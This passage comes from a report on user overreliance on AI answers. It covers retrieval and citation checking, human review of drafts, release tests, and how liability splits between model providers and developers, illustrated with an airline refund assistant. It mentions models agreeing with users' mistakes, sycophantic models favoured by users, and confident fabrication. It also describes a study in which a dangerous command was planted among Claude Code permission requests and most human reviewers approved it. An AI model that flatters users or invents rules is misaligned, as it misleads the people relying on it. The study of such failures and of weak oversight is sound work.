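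| The search missed the most relevant documents | 47% | 20% | 34% | It finds the rule for flights the airline cancels, not the rule for customers who cancel |
| The source didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% | It finds last year's rule, or the rule for another ticket type |
| The model misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% | It finds the right rule but leaves out the exception |
| The model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% | The customer calls her ticket refundable and the assistant goes along |

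In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a real decision, but the court had struck down the law in that decision. In another, Westlaw reported that a court had recognised players' ownership of what they made in the game Second Life, but the court had only been describing an announcement by the defendant.

These mistakes are harder to catch than an invented case because the link works and the page shares many words with the answer. A reader has to work out what the source establishes and whether it applies. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for testing legal tools on this relation between a claim and its source, including date and jurisdiction. For a refund, the equivalent details are the purchase date, route and ticket type. If the airline labels each rule with these details, the application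 can discard rules that don't apply before passing the rest to the model.

### Checking the answer automatically

Before an answer reaches the user, software can compare it with a record the model didn't write. The easiest check is whether the items named in the answer exist. A legal tool can look up each cited case in a database, and a coding assistant can look up each package name in the public registry.

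A package can exist and still be unsafe, though. The package that Bar Lanyado registered under an invented name would pass an existence check, and so would an attacker's. A company that wants protection from this attack needs a list of packages it has reviewed, and should block all others until someone reviews them.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether models can do a fuller check. They took excerpts from American appeal briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added some model-written case summaries. The models could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors overall. It found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated content, but only 53% of wrong page references. Most of the models found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases.

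About six in ten of GPT-5's warnings were false alarms. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Opus 4.8, about one in four of its warnings were false alarms, but it found only 63% of the errors. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of warnings in real drafts, where errors are rarer. A lawyer who finds that most warnings are wrong may start to dismiss them.

Many false alarms came from gaps in the CourtListener database. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup there couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as errors, while GPT-5 flagged 25% because it more often looked elsewhere. When a lookup finds nothing, the application should therefore run another search or have a person check the citation before judging it.

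The airline has an easier job because it has a complete record of its own fares. The application can require the model to give its conclusion in fixed fields, such as ticket type, refundable or not, and deadline, and compare these with the booking system. It can also take the conclusion directly from the booking system and use the model only to put it into words. The developer then needs to check only that the wording matches the conclusion.

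If a check fails, the application should withhold the claim along with the citation. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing it. They suspect that the software suppressed citations to overruled cases after the model wrote the answer. If so, suppressing the citation removed the reader's best chance of finding the mistake.

### Passing the question to a person

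The application should send the customer to an employee if it finds no applicable rule, if the automatic check contradicts the answer, or if a mistake would cost her a lot. The employee can answer the question from scratch or approve a draft from the assistant. Approving a draft is faster, but the employee then becomes another user with the same tendency to overrely on the model. Microsoft's (2024) research review notes that companies and governments count on human oversight to limit harm from AI, but overreliance makes it harder for the overseers to notice and correct mistakes.

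The best figures on approval habits come from coding agents. Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic, through a research company, paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline may be because people who approve everything quickly see more requests, so they make up more of the later group.

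Anthropic published these figures to support replacing permission requests with its own automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers were also working on someone else's project, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which would normally make people more careful.

Users were less passive when Claude Code presented a plan for approval, which they rejected 39% of the time. Many probably wanted a different approach and hadn't found an error, but they must have read the plan. A plan covers a lot of work at once, whereas a developer may see dozens or hundreds of permission requests in a day. An airline that wants its staff to read drafts should send them few, and only ones that raise a real question.

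### What makes a review worth having

A reviewer needs enough time to check each draft. If the application sends 300 drafts a day to one employee who has seven hours, the employee has 84 seconds per draft to read the question, find the booking, read the rule and correct the draft. A rushed reviewer may reject a bad draft and replace it with another wrong answer, as hurried participants sometimes did with Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson cite several cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time for not checking citations.

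The reviewer also needs information that didn't come from the model. An employee who sees only the draft and the passage it cites can't tell that a different rule applies. The screen should show the booking and the fare conditions from the airline's own system, preferably before it shows the draft. However, the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed gave only mixed support for having people judge a case first.

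Finally, the airline needs to know how many errors its reviewers miss. An approval rate of 97% could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them. The airline can measure this by adding a few drafts with known errors to the queue each week and making sure they never reach customers, even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, they probably miss around 30% of similar errors.

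Telling reviewers immediately when they miss an error might also improve their work. Payment and immediate feedback together led Shaw and Nave's participants to reject more wrong answers, but nobody has shown that this works for an employee who has already reviewed hundreds of drafts that day. Anthropic's study provides no evidence on this, because each tester saw only one planted command.

### Microsoft's questions for product teams

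Microsoft's *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil, 2025) is a procedure for working out where a product needs such controls. Product teams first assess the risk, then pursue three goals in the interface and test whether they have met them. The framework is for products whose answers draw on a reliable source of data, so it applies to the refund assistant.

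| | What a team should ask | For the refund assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk: mistakes | What kinds are there, how often do they occur, and how easily can users spot them? | Wrong ticket type, old rule, missing exception. Customers can rarely spot any of these |
| Risk: impact | What happens if users accept them, and does it depend on the task? | A lost fare of several hundred dollars. A wrong answer about seats costs much less |
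| Risk: users | Which groups are more likely to overrely? | People who seldom fly and don't know the fare names |
| Goal: realistic expectations | Do users understand what the system can do, how it works and where it fails? | Do customers realise that the assistant writes its answers and may leave out a condition? |
| Goal: a signal to verify | Do users know they need to review the output, and does the product encourage this before they act? | Does anything make them confirm their ticket type before they cancel? |
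| Goal: easy verification | Can users find the sources and explanations, are these reliable, and do they help? | Can customers see the sentence that applies to them, in its current version? |

Microsoft also advises teams to imagine the headlines if users overrelied on the product. Air Canada's chatbot has already drawn this kind of publicity.

Teams can assess the risk by measuring errors systematically, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the system fail), collecting user feedback and surveying users. They can judge the interface by watching people use it and recording accuracy, time and satisfaction. Microsoft warns that many remedies can backfire; for instance, the mere presence of sources can make people trust an answer more. It also notes that users may find rare mistakes harder to detect.

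The main weakness of Microsoft's framework is that it sets no limit on acceptable overreliance, so a team could answer every question and still not know whether to release the product. Its suggested remedies are also all interface changes. For the refund assistant, looking up the ticket type automatically would probably prevent more harm than any of them.

### A release test with planted errors

A small team can fill the first gap in perhaps two weeks by measuring how often the assistant is wrong and how often customers act on its wrong answers.

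To measure the error rate, staff who know the fare rules check the assistant's answers to 500 real past questions. The assistant must run with all its controls on so the team can see which errors still get through.

To measure the acceptance rate, the team recruits 100 people who resemble its customers and gives each of them five bookings, one at a time. For each booking, participants ask the assistant about a refund, then choose whether to cancel, keep the ticket or phone the airline. Four answers are right and one, in a random position, is wrong, because a higher share of errors would make people unusually suspicious. The wrong answers should be ones that the assistant or an earlier version of it has actually given. Participants can open the fare rules or search the web, as customers can, and lose part of a bonus if they act on a wrong answer. At the end, the team tells them which answer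 was wrong.

The main measure is the error rate multiplied by the acceptance rate on wrong answers, which estimates the share of questions that end with a customer acting on a false rule. The airline should set a limit on that share before seeing the results. If the limit is 1% and each mistake costs $50, customers lose up to $500 per 1,000 questions, while right answers save them about $4,000 if people follow 80% of them and save $5 each time. Customers as a group would still gain if the share were several times higher, but the limit should be well below break-even because the losses fall on the few people who believed the airline's assistant.

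Samples this small can mislead, so the team should use the upper end of the plausible range for each number (here, a one-sided 95% limit). The results below are invented:

| | Wrong answers in 500 | Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First version | 5 (1.0%, at most about 2.1%) | 55 (at most about 64%) | 0.55% | 1.3% |
| With the automatic ticket check | 2 (0.4%, at most about 1.3%) | 55 (at most about 64%) | 0.22% | 0.8% |

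The first version fails and the second passes. The team has to repeat both parts of the test for the second version, because the errors that an automatic check misses may be the most convincing ones. If staff found no errors in 500 answers, the error rate would probably be below 0.6%, and the assistant would pass even if customers accepted every wrong answer.

The test should also require participants to act on at least 80% of the right answers. Otherwise, a team could pass by making the assistant so discouraging that nobody follows it. An airline whose assistant also handles rebooking or medical clearance should run the test separately for each, with a stricter limit where mistakes do more harm.

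### Watching the assistant after release

Once real customers use the assistant, the airline can look for people who asked about a refund, cancelled soon afterwards and then had their claim rejected. It should read those conversations first, because they show wrong answers that people acted on. This search would find the refund customer within weeks.

A customer who was entitled to a refund but believed the assistant when it said she wasn't would never file a claim, so complaints wouldn't reveal the error. To find such errors, staff have to check a random sample of all answers, including those nobody complained about. If they check 200 answers a week and 1% are wrong, they would find two errors in an average week. They would soon notice a rise to 5%, but a rise to 2% could take a month or more to notice.

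The team should also repeat the release test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the documents. Newer models aren't always better at a particular task. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of false citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.2% for the best mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1.

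## Whether the main duty should fall on developers or providers

In March 2023, OpenAI gave application developers the larger part. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* has a section on overreliance, which states that mitigation needs several defences and "especially depends on downstream interventions by developers". It asked developers to:

- give users detailed documentation of what the system can and can't do, with guidance on getting good results from it
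- avoid misleading claims about the system, such as implying that it is human, and consider how changes to its style, tone or apparent personality might affect users
- tell users that they need to evaluate the output critically

These requests all concern what developers tell users, and none involves grounding answers in documents, checking them automatically, or measuring how often people accept wrong ones. The airline could have followed them all and still released an assistant that made up a refund rule.

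OpenAI said it already used documentation and hedging language in the model to address overreliance, but admitted that the hedging might make the problem worse. Some of its early studies, for which it gave no figures, suggested that users come to trust a model because it seems cautious. That trust would be misplaced, since GPT-4 often made things up without expressing doubt. OpenAI added that users might stop noticing the hedges over time.

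Kim and colleagues' medical experiment gave no clear sign that seeing doubt in some answers made people accept more of the wrong answers that expressed none. But each person answered only eight questions, and the trust OpenAI described might take longer to develop.

OpenAI also did more at the model level than its advice to developers suggests. It trained GPT-4 on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, and had the model list and rewrite its own hallucinations to produce more training examples. It reported that accuracy on factual tests rose from 30% for an earlier version to about 60%.

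It isn't clear whether OpenAI still holds the 2023 position. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes building in safeguards before release in ChatGPT or the API, and the company's Model Spec tells models to indicate uncertainty, but a provider could do both and still expect developers to do most of the work. Microsoft sells both access to models and its own products. Its 2025 framework is closer to the 2023 position, since it is for product teams and suggests only interface changes.

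### The case for developers

Developers know what their product is for. A wrong answer about a refund does far more harm than a wrong film title, so a provider whose model handles both can't choose one confidence threshold that suits both. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when a system should pass a request to a stronger model or a person, includes retries, human review and failures in its cost per request. It treats the probability of each kind of failure as dependent on the deployment as well as the system. It also sets a fixed limit on severe harms instead of including them in that cost. This requires deciding which harms are severe, which a hospital's developer can do better than a company that sells the same model to hospitals and game studios. Bo and colleagues likewise conclude that practitioners must consider the context of use, because reducing overreliance can increase underreliance.

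However, developers who know their product may not know its risks. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-management roles. Of the survey respondents, 77% said they or their team were unclear about what responsible use of generative AI looks like. One interviewee said many people don't know what to test or how to think about the risk. Developers can also pass some of what they know to the model. Kalai and colleagues got better scores from GPT-5 and Grok 4 just by telling them the penalty for a wrong answer.

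Developers control the interface and the steps around the model, and many seem to rely on these to make their products reliable. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that build agents and a survey of practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in pilot or full use. Of the surveyed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. Products for outside customers had particularly tight limits, such as searching only specified documents and requiring human approval at critical steps. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams achieve reliability mostly by designing the whole system well rather than by improving the model.

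This is good evidence that developers have useful tools, but weaker evidence that the tools work, because the teams described their own practices and nobody audited the results. Human approval helps only if the person reads what they approve, and Claude Code's users approve more than nine in ten of its permission requests.

Instructions to the model are less dependable than fixed steps. *Prototyping with Prompts* describes a 2024 design study in which 39 practitioners built prototypes over 13 sessions. The models were very sensitive to the wording of instructions, and teams tended to fit their designs too closely to the examples they tried. An instruction that produces suitable caveats on a few sample questions may therefore not do so on others.

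Developers can also measure what happens after an answer appears. The airline can see whether a customer cancelled and whether it later rejected her claim, while the provider sees only the conversation. But developers often don't use this advantage. Fifteen of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues studied had no set of test tasks with expected results, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Some teams, such as those working on insurance, couldn't get quick feedback and learned of errors through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

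Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to judge the output, and these people could be the end users. Relying on end users' judgments is a poor way to detect overreliance, because a wrong answer that the user believes counts as a success.

### The case for providers

False statements and confident wording often begin in training, which most developers can't change. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) points out that the company in contact with the user may lack the knowledge, technical capacity or power to correct a hallucination. The paper considers it almost impossible to make that company alone responsible for corrections.

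But many errors begin in the application. Magesh and colleagues found that a failed search for documents contributed to nearly half of Lexis+ AI's errors. If the airline's assistant retrieves last year's fare rules, the provider can't fix that by training the model better.

A change to the model reaches every application that uses it, including those whose developers do nothing about overreliance. This is efficient when the change suits everyone, but OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that it often doesn't. Its example was the sentence "I will kill you", which is unacceptable from a children's chatbot but may be fine in a story. Similarly, a caveat that protects a patient may be useless to a novelist.

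OpenAI warned that if several banks used GPT-4 to think about economic risks, they might unintentionally make similar decisions and endanger the whole financial system. Ibrahim and colleagues raise a similar concern about hospitals and other critical services that buy the same AI. A developer at one bank would see nothing unusual in that bank's records, so only the provider or a regulator is well placed to notice this kind of overreliance.

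Developers also have little access to the model. Seventeen of the 20 teams studied by Pan and colleagues used closed models, whose internal workings they couldn't inspect. One product manager interviewed by Smith and colleagues complained that he couldn't tell what biases or values had gone into tuning the models he used. Many providers don't supply a confidence score that a developer could use to decide when to withhold an answer.

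More access might change less than this suggests, though. Fourteen of the 20 teams did not train their models further, partly because a new model version can make that work obsolete. Developers can also create their own confidence signals. Some teams had a second model score each response, sent low-scoring ones to experts, and had people check a random sample of the rest. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check is another option, but it takes three model calls instead of one, and each developer has to build and pay for it separately.

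Finally, a new model can change an application's behaviour without the developer changing anything else. Pan and colleagues report that prompts and tests become fitted to a particular model and can break with newer ones. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. A developer can repeat its tests after each update, but the 15 teams without a test set could not. They would probably learn about a new kind of error from their users, if those users noticed it.

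These arguments support giving each party duties that match what it can change. They don't show that either could do the other's work.

### When the provider runs the product

The disagreement matters less for a product such as ChatGPT, because the provider is also the developer. OpenAI trains the model, designs the interface and can test two versions of a warning on its own users. Its advice to developers therefore applied to itself. In 2023, it described ChatGPT as its primary method of direct deployment and wrote in the same document that warnings and user education were essential features of a product.

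ChatGPT has no single known task. Users ask it about both films and drug doses, so OpenAI can't set one threshold for all questions. The company could still treat topics differently, for instance by putting a link to a reliable source beside each dose.

It is also reasonable to judge what a provider asks of developers by what the provider does in its own product. If OpenAI tried a measure in ChatGPT and found that it led people to accept fewer wrong answers, developers would have a good reason to copy it. If OpenAI declined to use a measure because people disliked it, it would be hard to blame a small developer for doing the same.

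### Whether developers will add friction

A duty on developers may accomplish little if careful products lose customers. Kim and colleagues found that people were less willing to use an assistant that expressed doubt in the first person, and Buçinca and colleagues found that people performed best with the designs they liked least. The risk of losing customers is greater for a general writing assistant, which competes with dozens of others, than for an airline, which is unlikely to lose a customer over its refund page.

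Product managers describe pressure in this direction. One told Smith and colleagues that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Lack of incentives was a problem for 37% of the survey respondents. Some managers, usually in larger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with responsible use. The interviewees thought their role was to uphold standards set by senior management, and that they could not stop a product independently. Earlier research, however, had found that engineers and ethicists saw product managers as the decision-makers.

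Of the eight practices the survey asked about, the most common was protecting private data (47%) and the least common was adversarial testing, or red-teaming (14%). None of the eight involved measuring whether users accept wrong answers. The respondents included people in marketing and design, and people who only used AI in their own work, so these figures don't describe application developers alone.

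Management support was associated with more careful practice. The odds that a respondent reported adversarial testing were about 14 times as high if the company had a policy on generative AI. The difference in likelihood is smaller than the difference in odds. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, about 43% of people with one would, which is a little under nine times the share. The policy may not have caused the difference, because a company that cares about safety will probably both write a policy and test its products.

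Pan and colleagues' results look more encouraging, because most of the teams they studied did add friction. But 52% of the surveyed agents mainly served the company's own employees, who can't usually switch to a competitor's product. Two-thirds of the agents could take minutes or longer to respond, so a pause for human review caused relatively little disruption. These conditions don't hold for most consumer chatbots. Neither study measured the most important outcome, whether users leave a product that makes them check answers.

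Providers face commercial pressure too, since users tend to prefer sycophantic models. Moving the duty from developers to providers therefore doesn't remove the conflict of interest, though it reduces the number of companies a regulator or the public has to watch.

### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a forum post, gives the example of a steam train whose sparks set crops on fire. If the cheapest way to prevent fires is for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily, it may seem sensible for the farmer to bear most of the loss.

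An invented example shows how this might work for overreliance. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 10% of them wrong, and users accept half of the wrong ones. The provider could halve the error rate, but users would then check less carefully and accept 80% of the remaining errors. The developer could reduce acceptance to 30% by making answers easier to check.

| | Wrong answers | Acceptance rate | Accepted errors |
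| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither acts | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Only the provider acts | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Only the developer acts | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Both act | 50 | 30% | 15 |

In a hypothetical case, each accepted error costs $50, the provider's improvement costs $300 per 1,000 answers, and the developer's costs $400. Acting alone, the provider prevents $500 of harm, for a net gain of $200, while the developer prevents $1,000, for a net gain of $600. The developer is the cheapest cost avoider because it prevents each error for $20 instead of $30. But if both act, they prevent $1,750 of harm for $700, a net gain of $1,050. A rule that put the whole duty on the developer and got nothing from the provider would give up $450 of that gain.

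The comparison depends heavily on how much users relax their checking when errors become rarer. If users still accepted 50% of errors after the provider halved the number of errors, only 25 would get through, and the provider acting alone would do better than the developer acting alone. If users accepted 60%, the two would be equally effective.

User behaviour also determines whether each party's work makes the other's more valuable. In the table, the developer prevents 20 accepted errors by acting alone and 25 if the provider has already acted, because making outputs easier to check stops users from becoming less careful as the model improves. If users would have stayed careful without the easier check, the developer would prevent only 10 after the provider's improvement.

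A change that reduces accepted errors can also make people reject more right answers. Suppose the developer's change lowers the share of right answers people follow from 90% to 80%. With 900 right answers, each worth $5 when followed, this loses $450, compared with the $1,000 saved by preventing 20 accepted errors. If each accepted error cost $20 instead of $50, the change would save only $400 and do slightly more harm than good, even if it were free to make. The provider can cause the same kind of loss if it reduces errors by making the model decline more questions.

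In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue applies Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider" to financial and legal advice. He concludes that the AI's developer or the adviser may well be the party that can prevent negligent advice at the lowest cost. He wouldn't make them cover ordinary market losses, which they can't control. This limit is sensible, but it doesn't settle which of the companies behind the AI should be liable.

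### When both parties need to take care

In theory, it may not matter which party has the main duty. The forum post describes the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, which implies that parties who can bargain freely will reach the efficient result whoever bears the loss. In the table, a developer that bore every loss would gain $750 from the provider's improvement, because accepted errors would fall from 30 to 15. The developer would therefore be willing to pay the provider's $300 cost.

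In practice, an airline can't commission a better model by itself, because thousands of companies would share the benefit and each would prefer that the others paid. The airline also can't see how much the provider has invested in accuracy, and the customer isn't part of the negotiation.

In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) analyse a version of this problem with two parties, a provider and a professional user such as a doctor or an architect. The provider chooses how much to invest in accuracy, and the user can't observe that choice. The user decides whether to rely on the model's recommendation and whether to make the effort to check it. A mistake may harm a third party and damage the user's reputation.

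If the user is liable for the harm, he has the right incentive to check the output, but the provider has no incentive to invest in accuracy. If the provider is liable, it invests more, but the user has less reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the user liable is better only when this leads him to check and checking is important enough. They favour making the provider liable once the underlying technology is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary.

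Better technology can also let more errors through if it leads people to stop checking too soon. In their model, an unreliable recommendation is still right half the time by chance. Suppose 200 of 1,000 recommendations are unreliable, so 100 are wrong. If checking exposes half of the unreliable ones, 50 wrong recommendations get through. If better technology reduces the number of unreliable recommendations to 120 but the user stops checking, 60 wrong ones get through.

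A provider can lose part of the benefit of improved accuracy because users check answers less carefully, and the reverse can also happen. When users become better at catching errors, the provider may invest less in accuracy, so a developer that makes answers easier to check could lose part of the benefit.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the provider liable unless the user failed to check. This would give both parties a reason to be careful, but a court would need to know whether the user had really checked. A lawyer could perhaps show a record of opening each case in a legal database, but a court would find it harder to establish whether a doctor had thought critically about a diagnosis.

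The model fits the lawyer much better than the refund customer. A lawyer can easily find an invented case, and the harm falls partly on the client, so making the lawyer responsible encourages them to check. The customer already bears the loss, but that didn't lead her to check because she had no reason to think she needed to. The model also leaves out the application developer, who can make checking easier for everyone.

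Kretschmer and colleagues propose dividing liability by the source of the problem. For systems that companies keep updating, such as chatbots, the provider would be liable for problems that neither it nor the deploying company caused, such as facts that change after training. The two companies would share liability for problems that come from people's behaviour, such as attempts to manipulate the model. Kretschmer and colleagues expect shared liability to encourage the companies to cooperate on quick corrections.

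That division works less well for the airline. If a government changed the law on refunds, the proposal would seem to make the provider responsible for the outdated answer. But the airline has to follow the new law anyway and could update its documents in an afternoon. Sharing responsibility seems sounder as a general idea than this particular division of it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) also notes that users, deployers and developers could each be responsible to a different degree.

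If developers and providers share the duty, each could assume that the other has done the work. In Smith and colleagues' interviews, some managers had assumed this of another team when several teams were responsible. A shared duty therefore needs to give each company separate tasks. For example, the provider could be responsible for the accuracy of its confidence scores, and the developer for testing how often its users accept wrong answers.

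### Deploying organisations, users and regulators

Organisations that deploy an application, rather than its developer or the model provider, make some of the most effective decisions for reducing overreliance. A hospital decides how long a doctor has to review a recommendation, and a law firm decides whether anyone opens the cited cases before filing. A better model or interface won't help much if a reviewer has 84 seconds to check each draft. This is a strong argument for giving deploying organisations more responsibility, especially when the users are their own staff. It applies less to a small business that buys a finished assistant and can't see how it works.

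Another view is that users should learn to check outputs, since education could protect them across every product they use. But physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial did worse when given faulty advice, even after 20 hours of training on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues expect education to have limited benefits while a product's design still encourages people to rely on it.

*A Conditional Companion* (2026) reports on people with mental health disorders who use language models for support, many of whom thought they were responsible for using the models safely. It argues that companies should take on more of this responsibility, since someone who needs help can't reliably judge whether a problem is too serious for a chatbot. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) similarly argues that providers' rules give users obligations they often can't meet. Such rules may influence companies,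 which worry about lawsuits, but probably not the average individual.

Warnings can also confuse people about who is responsible. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, many participants blamed companies and developers, while others blamed the model or the user. Disclaimers made responsibility less clear. A company may therefore avoid some criticism by adding a disclaimer that does little to prevent harm.

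Regulation could solve the problem of competition. If every medical chatbot had to show its sources, no developer would lose customers to a rival that left them out. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that regulators can't enforce rules on overreliance without a precise way to measure it. A rule could also require something that doesn't work. Kretschmer and colleagues doubt the value of mandatory human oversight, because there are too many outputs to review, rare errors are hard to find in samples, and people may react too late. They would rather hold companies liable after harm occurs.

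Legal scholars also differ on what kind of liability would work best. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours treating AI like other products and focusing on defects, while Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would expand the law of negligence. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that courts took more than a decade to settle the liability of search engines and expects language models to take about as long.

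### Evidence that would decide between the positions

The most useful experiment would test each of two models with each of two interfaces. The airline could randomly give customers either its current model or one that makes half as many errors, and show them either the answer alone or the answer beside the exact fare rule for their ticket. The test should run for several weeks so that returning customers have time to learn how reliable the assistant is. Staff should correct any wrong answer before a customer loses money. The airline would record how many wrong answers customers accepted and how many right ones they followed.

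The result would show whether people relax enough to cancel out much of the provider's improvement. In the invented example, the two measures were equally effective at 60% acceptance. If real customers' acceptance stayed well below the equivalent point, that would support putting more of the duty on providers. If it rose above that point, or if the fare rule greatly reduced acceptance without making people reject right answers, the case for putting the duty on developers would be stronger.

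A test at one airline wouldn't settle the question for hospitals or coding tools. Researchers could repeat it in many applications and compare how much acceptance of wrong answers varies between applications that use the same model and between models in the same application. Greater variation between applications would suggest that developers have more influence, though differences in users and tasks would account for some of it.

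A provider could test the argument about access by giving a random half of its developers a calibrated confidence score. If those developers' users accepted fewer wrong answers, the missing information was an obstacle. If most of the developers ignored the score, the obstacle was more likely a lack of time or incentive, and releasing more information alone wouldn't fix it.

Product teams could answer the question about friction most easily, because many already compare versions of their products on live users. After adding a check, they would need to track for a few months how many people stop using the product and how many errors the check prevents. If few people leave, developers lose one of their better excuses for omitting the check. If many leave, a rule covering all competing products becomes more attractive than asking each developer to act alone.

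## How contracts and law divide the duty

Developers must accept a provider's terms before using its model, and those terms already assign responsibility for preventing overreliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make the customer, meaning the developer or deploying organisation that holds the account, responsible for judging whether the output is good enough. All three also require some human involvement where a mistake could do serious harm.

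### What providers require of developers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (effective 20 November 2026) forbid automating high-stakes actions without human review in twelve areas, including medicine, law, insurance and employment. They also require "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" for building or offering a tool that gives other people tailored advice that requires a licence. OpenAI doesn't define appropriate involvement, so the developer of a medical chatbot can't tell whether a doctor has to read every answer or only help design the product.

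Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes an earlier version, which barred the "provision" of such advice without a professional but didn't mention tools. The new wording applies to whoever builds or offers the tool, which puts the duty more clearly on developers.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific, listing eleven areas in which a recommendation about an individual counts as high-risk. (ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.) Before such a recommendation reaches someone who might rely on it, or becomes a decision, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output and any licence the law requires, and remains responsible for the output's accuracy. The individual must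 also be told clearly that AI helped produce the advice or decision.

General information is exempt. A chatbot built on Claude may explain how migraines work without a reviewer, but if it interprets a particular person's headache, a qualified reviewer has to check the answer before that person sees it. A developer that followed this rule could hardly offer instant diagnosis. The rule binds Anthropic's users but not Anthropic, so someone who asks Claude about their own headache in Anthropic's app gets an answer that no one has reviewed.

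Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) go further on medicine and ban using the service in clinical practice or to provide medical advice, even with a reviewer. Google Cloud has separate terms. On other subjects, Google leaves more to the developer, who must choose the "factuality tools" the application needs.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human review | Required for high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | A qualified person must review high-risk advice and decisions about individuals | Human supervision required for automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk areas |
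| Disclosure | No general rule in the usage policies, but nobody may imply that the AI holds a professional licence | Required for high-risk advice and decisions, and for every consumer chatbot | Nobody may pass output off as purely human work in order to deceive |
| Medical advice | Allowed with appropriate involvement by a licensed professional | Allowed after review by a qualified person | Banned in the Gemini API |

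Google's rule on human supervision comes from Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which applies across its products.

These rules mostly don't apply to the refund assistant. None of the lists of high-risk areas includes refunds, though a lawyer might argue that telling a customer whether she is owed money is advice on her legal rights. If the assistant ran on Claude, the airline would have to tell customers that they were talking to AI. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* would also require the airline to tell them not to rely on factual claims in the output without checking them independently. This amounts to a general disclaimer, and there is little evidence that such disclaimers change what people do.

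One of Google's terms could make overreliance harder to study. Developers can have Gemini base its answers on Google Search results, which come with links. Google lets developers monitor general use of the application but forbids them to track whether a user clicked a particular link in these answers, so they can't record whether customers opened the source for a wrong answer. Developers also may not mix other content into the answer without written permission, which they would probably need to insert a warning beside a doubtful sentence. The terms do allow developers to store answers for up to two years to evaluate how they display them.

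### What providers disclaim

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of the output. OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation in all material respects, but not that the output will be accurate. Anthropic likewise disclaims any warranty of accuracy.

Both companies exclude indirect losses and cap most other liability at what the customer paid them in the previous 12 months. Suppose the airline pays $1,000 a year for 100,000 refund answers. If 1% of the answers are wrong, and its customers act on half of those and lose $50 each, compensating all 500 would cost the airline $25,000. It could recover at most $1,000 from the provider, even if it proved that the provider had breached the contract. It might recover nothing, because compensation paid to customers may count as an indirect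 loss.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ more on lawsuits by outsiders. If the refund customer sued OpenAI over the airline's assistant, the airline would have to cover OpenAI's costs, because OpenAI requires customers to indemnify it against claims related to their applications. Anthropic requires this only when the claim relates to data the customer or its users supplied, or to a breach of certain rules. Neither contract's cap limits these payments. Both providers also indemnify customers, but only against claims over intellectual property such as copyright, so neither promises to cover a customer sued because a user acted on a false answer.

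Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), people outside Europe who use ChatGPT directly agree to use the output at their "sole risk" and not to treat it as a sole source of truth. OpenAI limits its liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the user paid for the service over 12 months, as far as local law permits.

The contracts therefore give a provider little direct financial reason to prevent wrong answers, though it still has a commercial reason, since customers can switch to a more accurate model. The developer may not be able to negotiate better terms.

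### Enforcement

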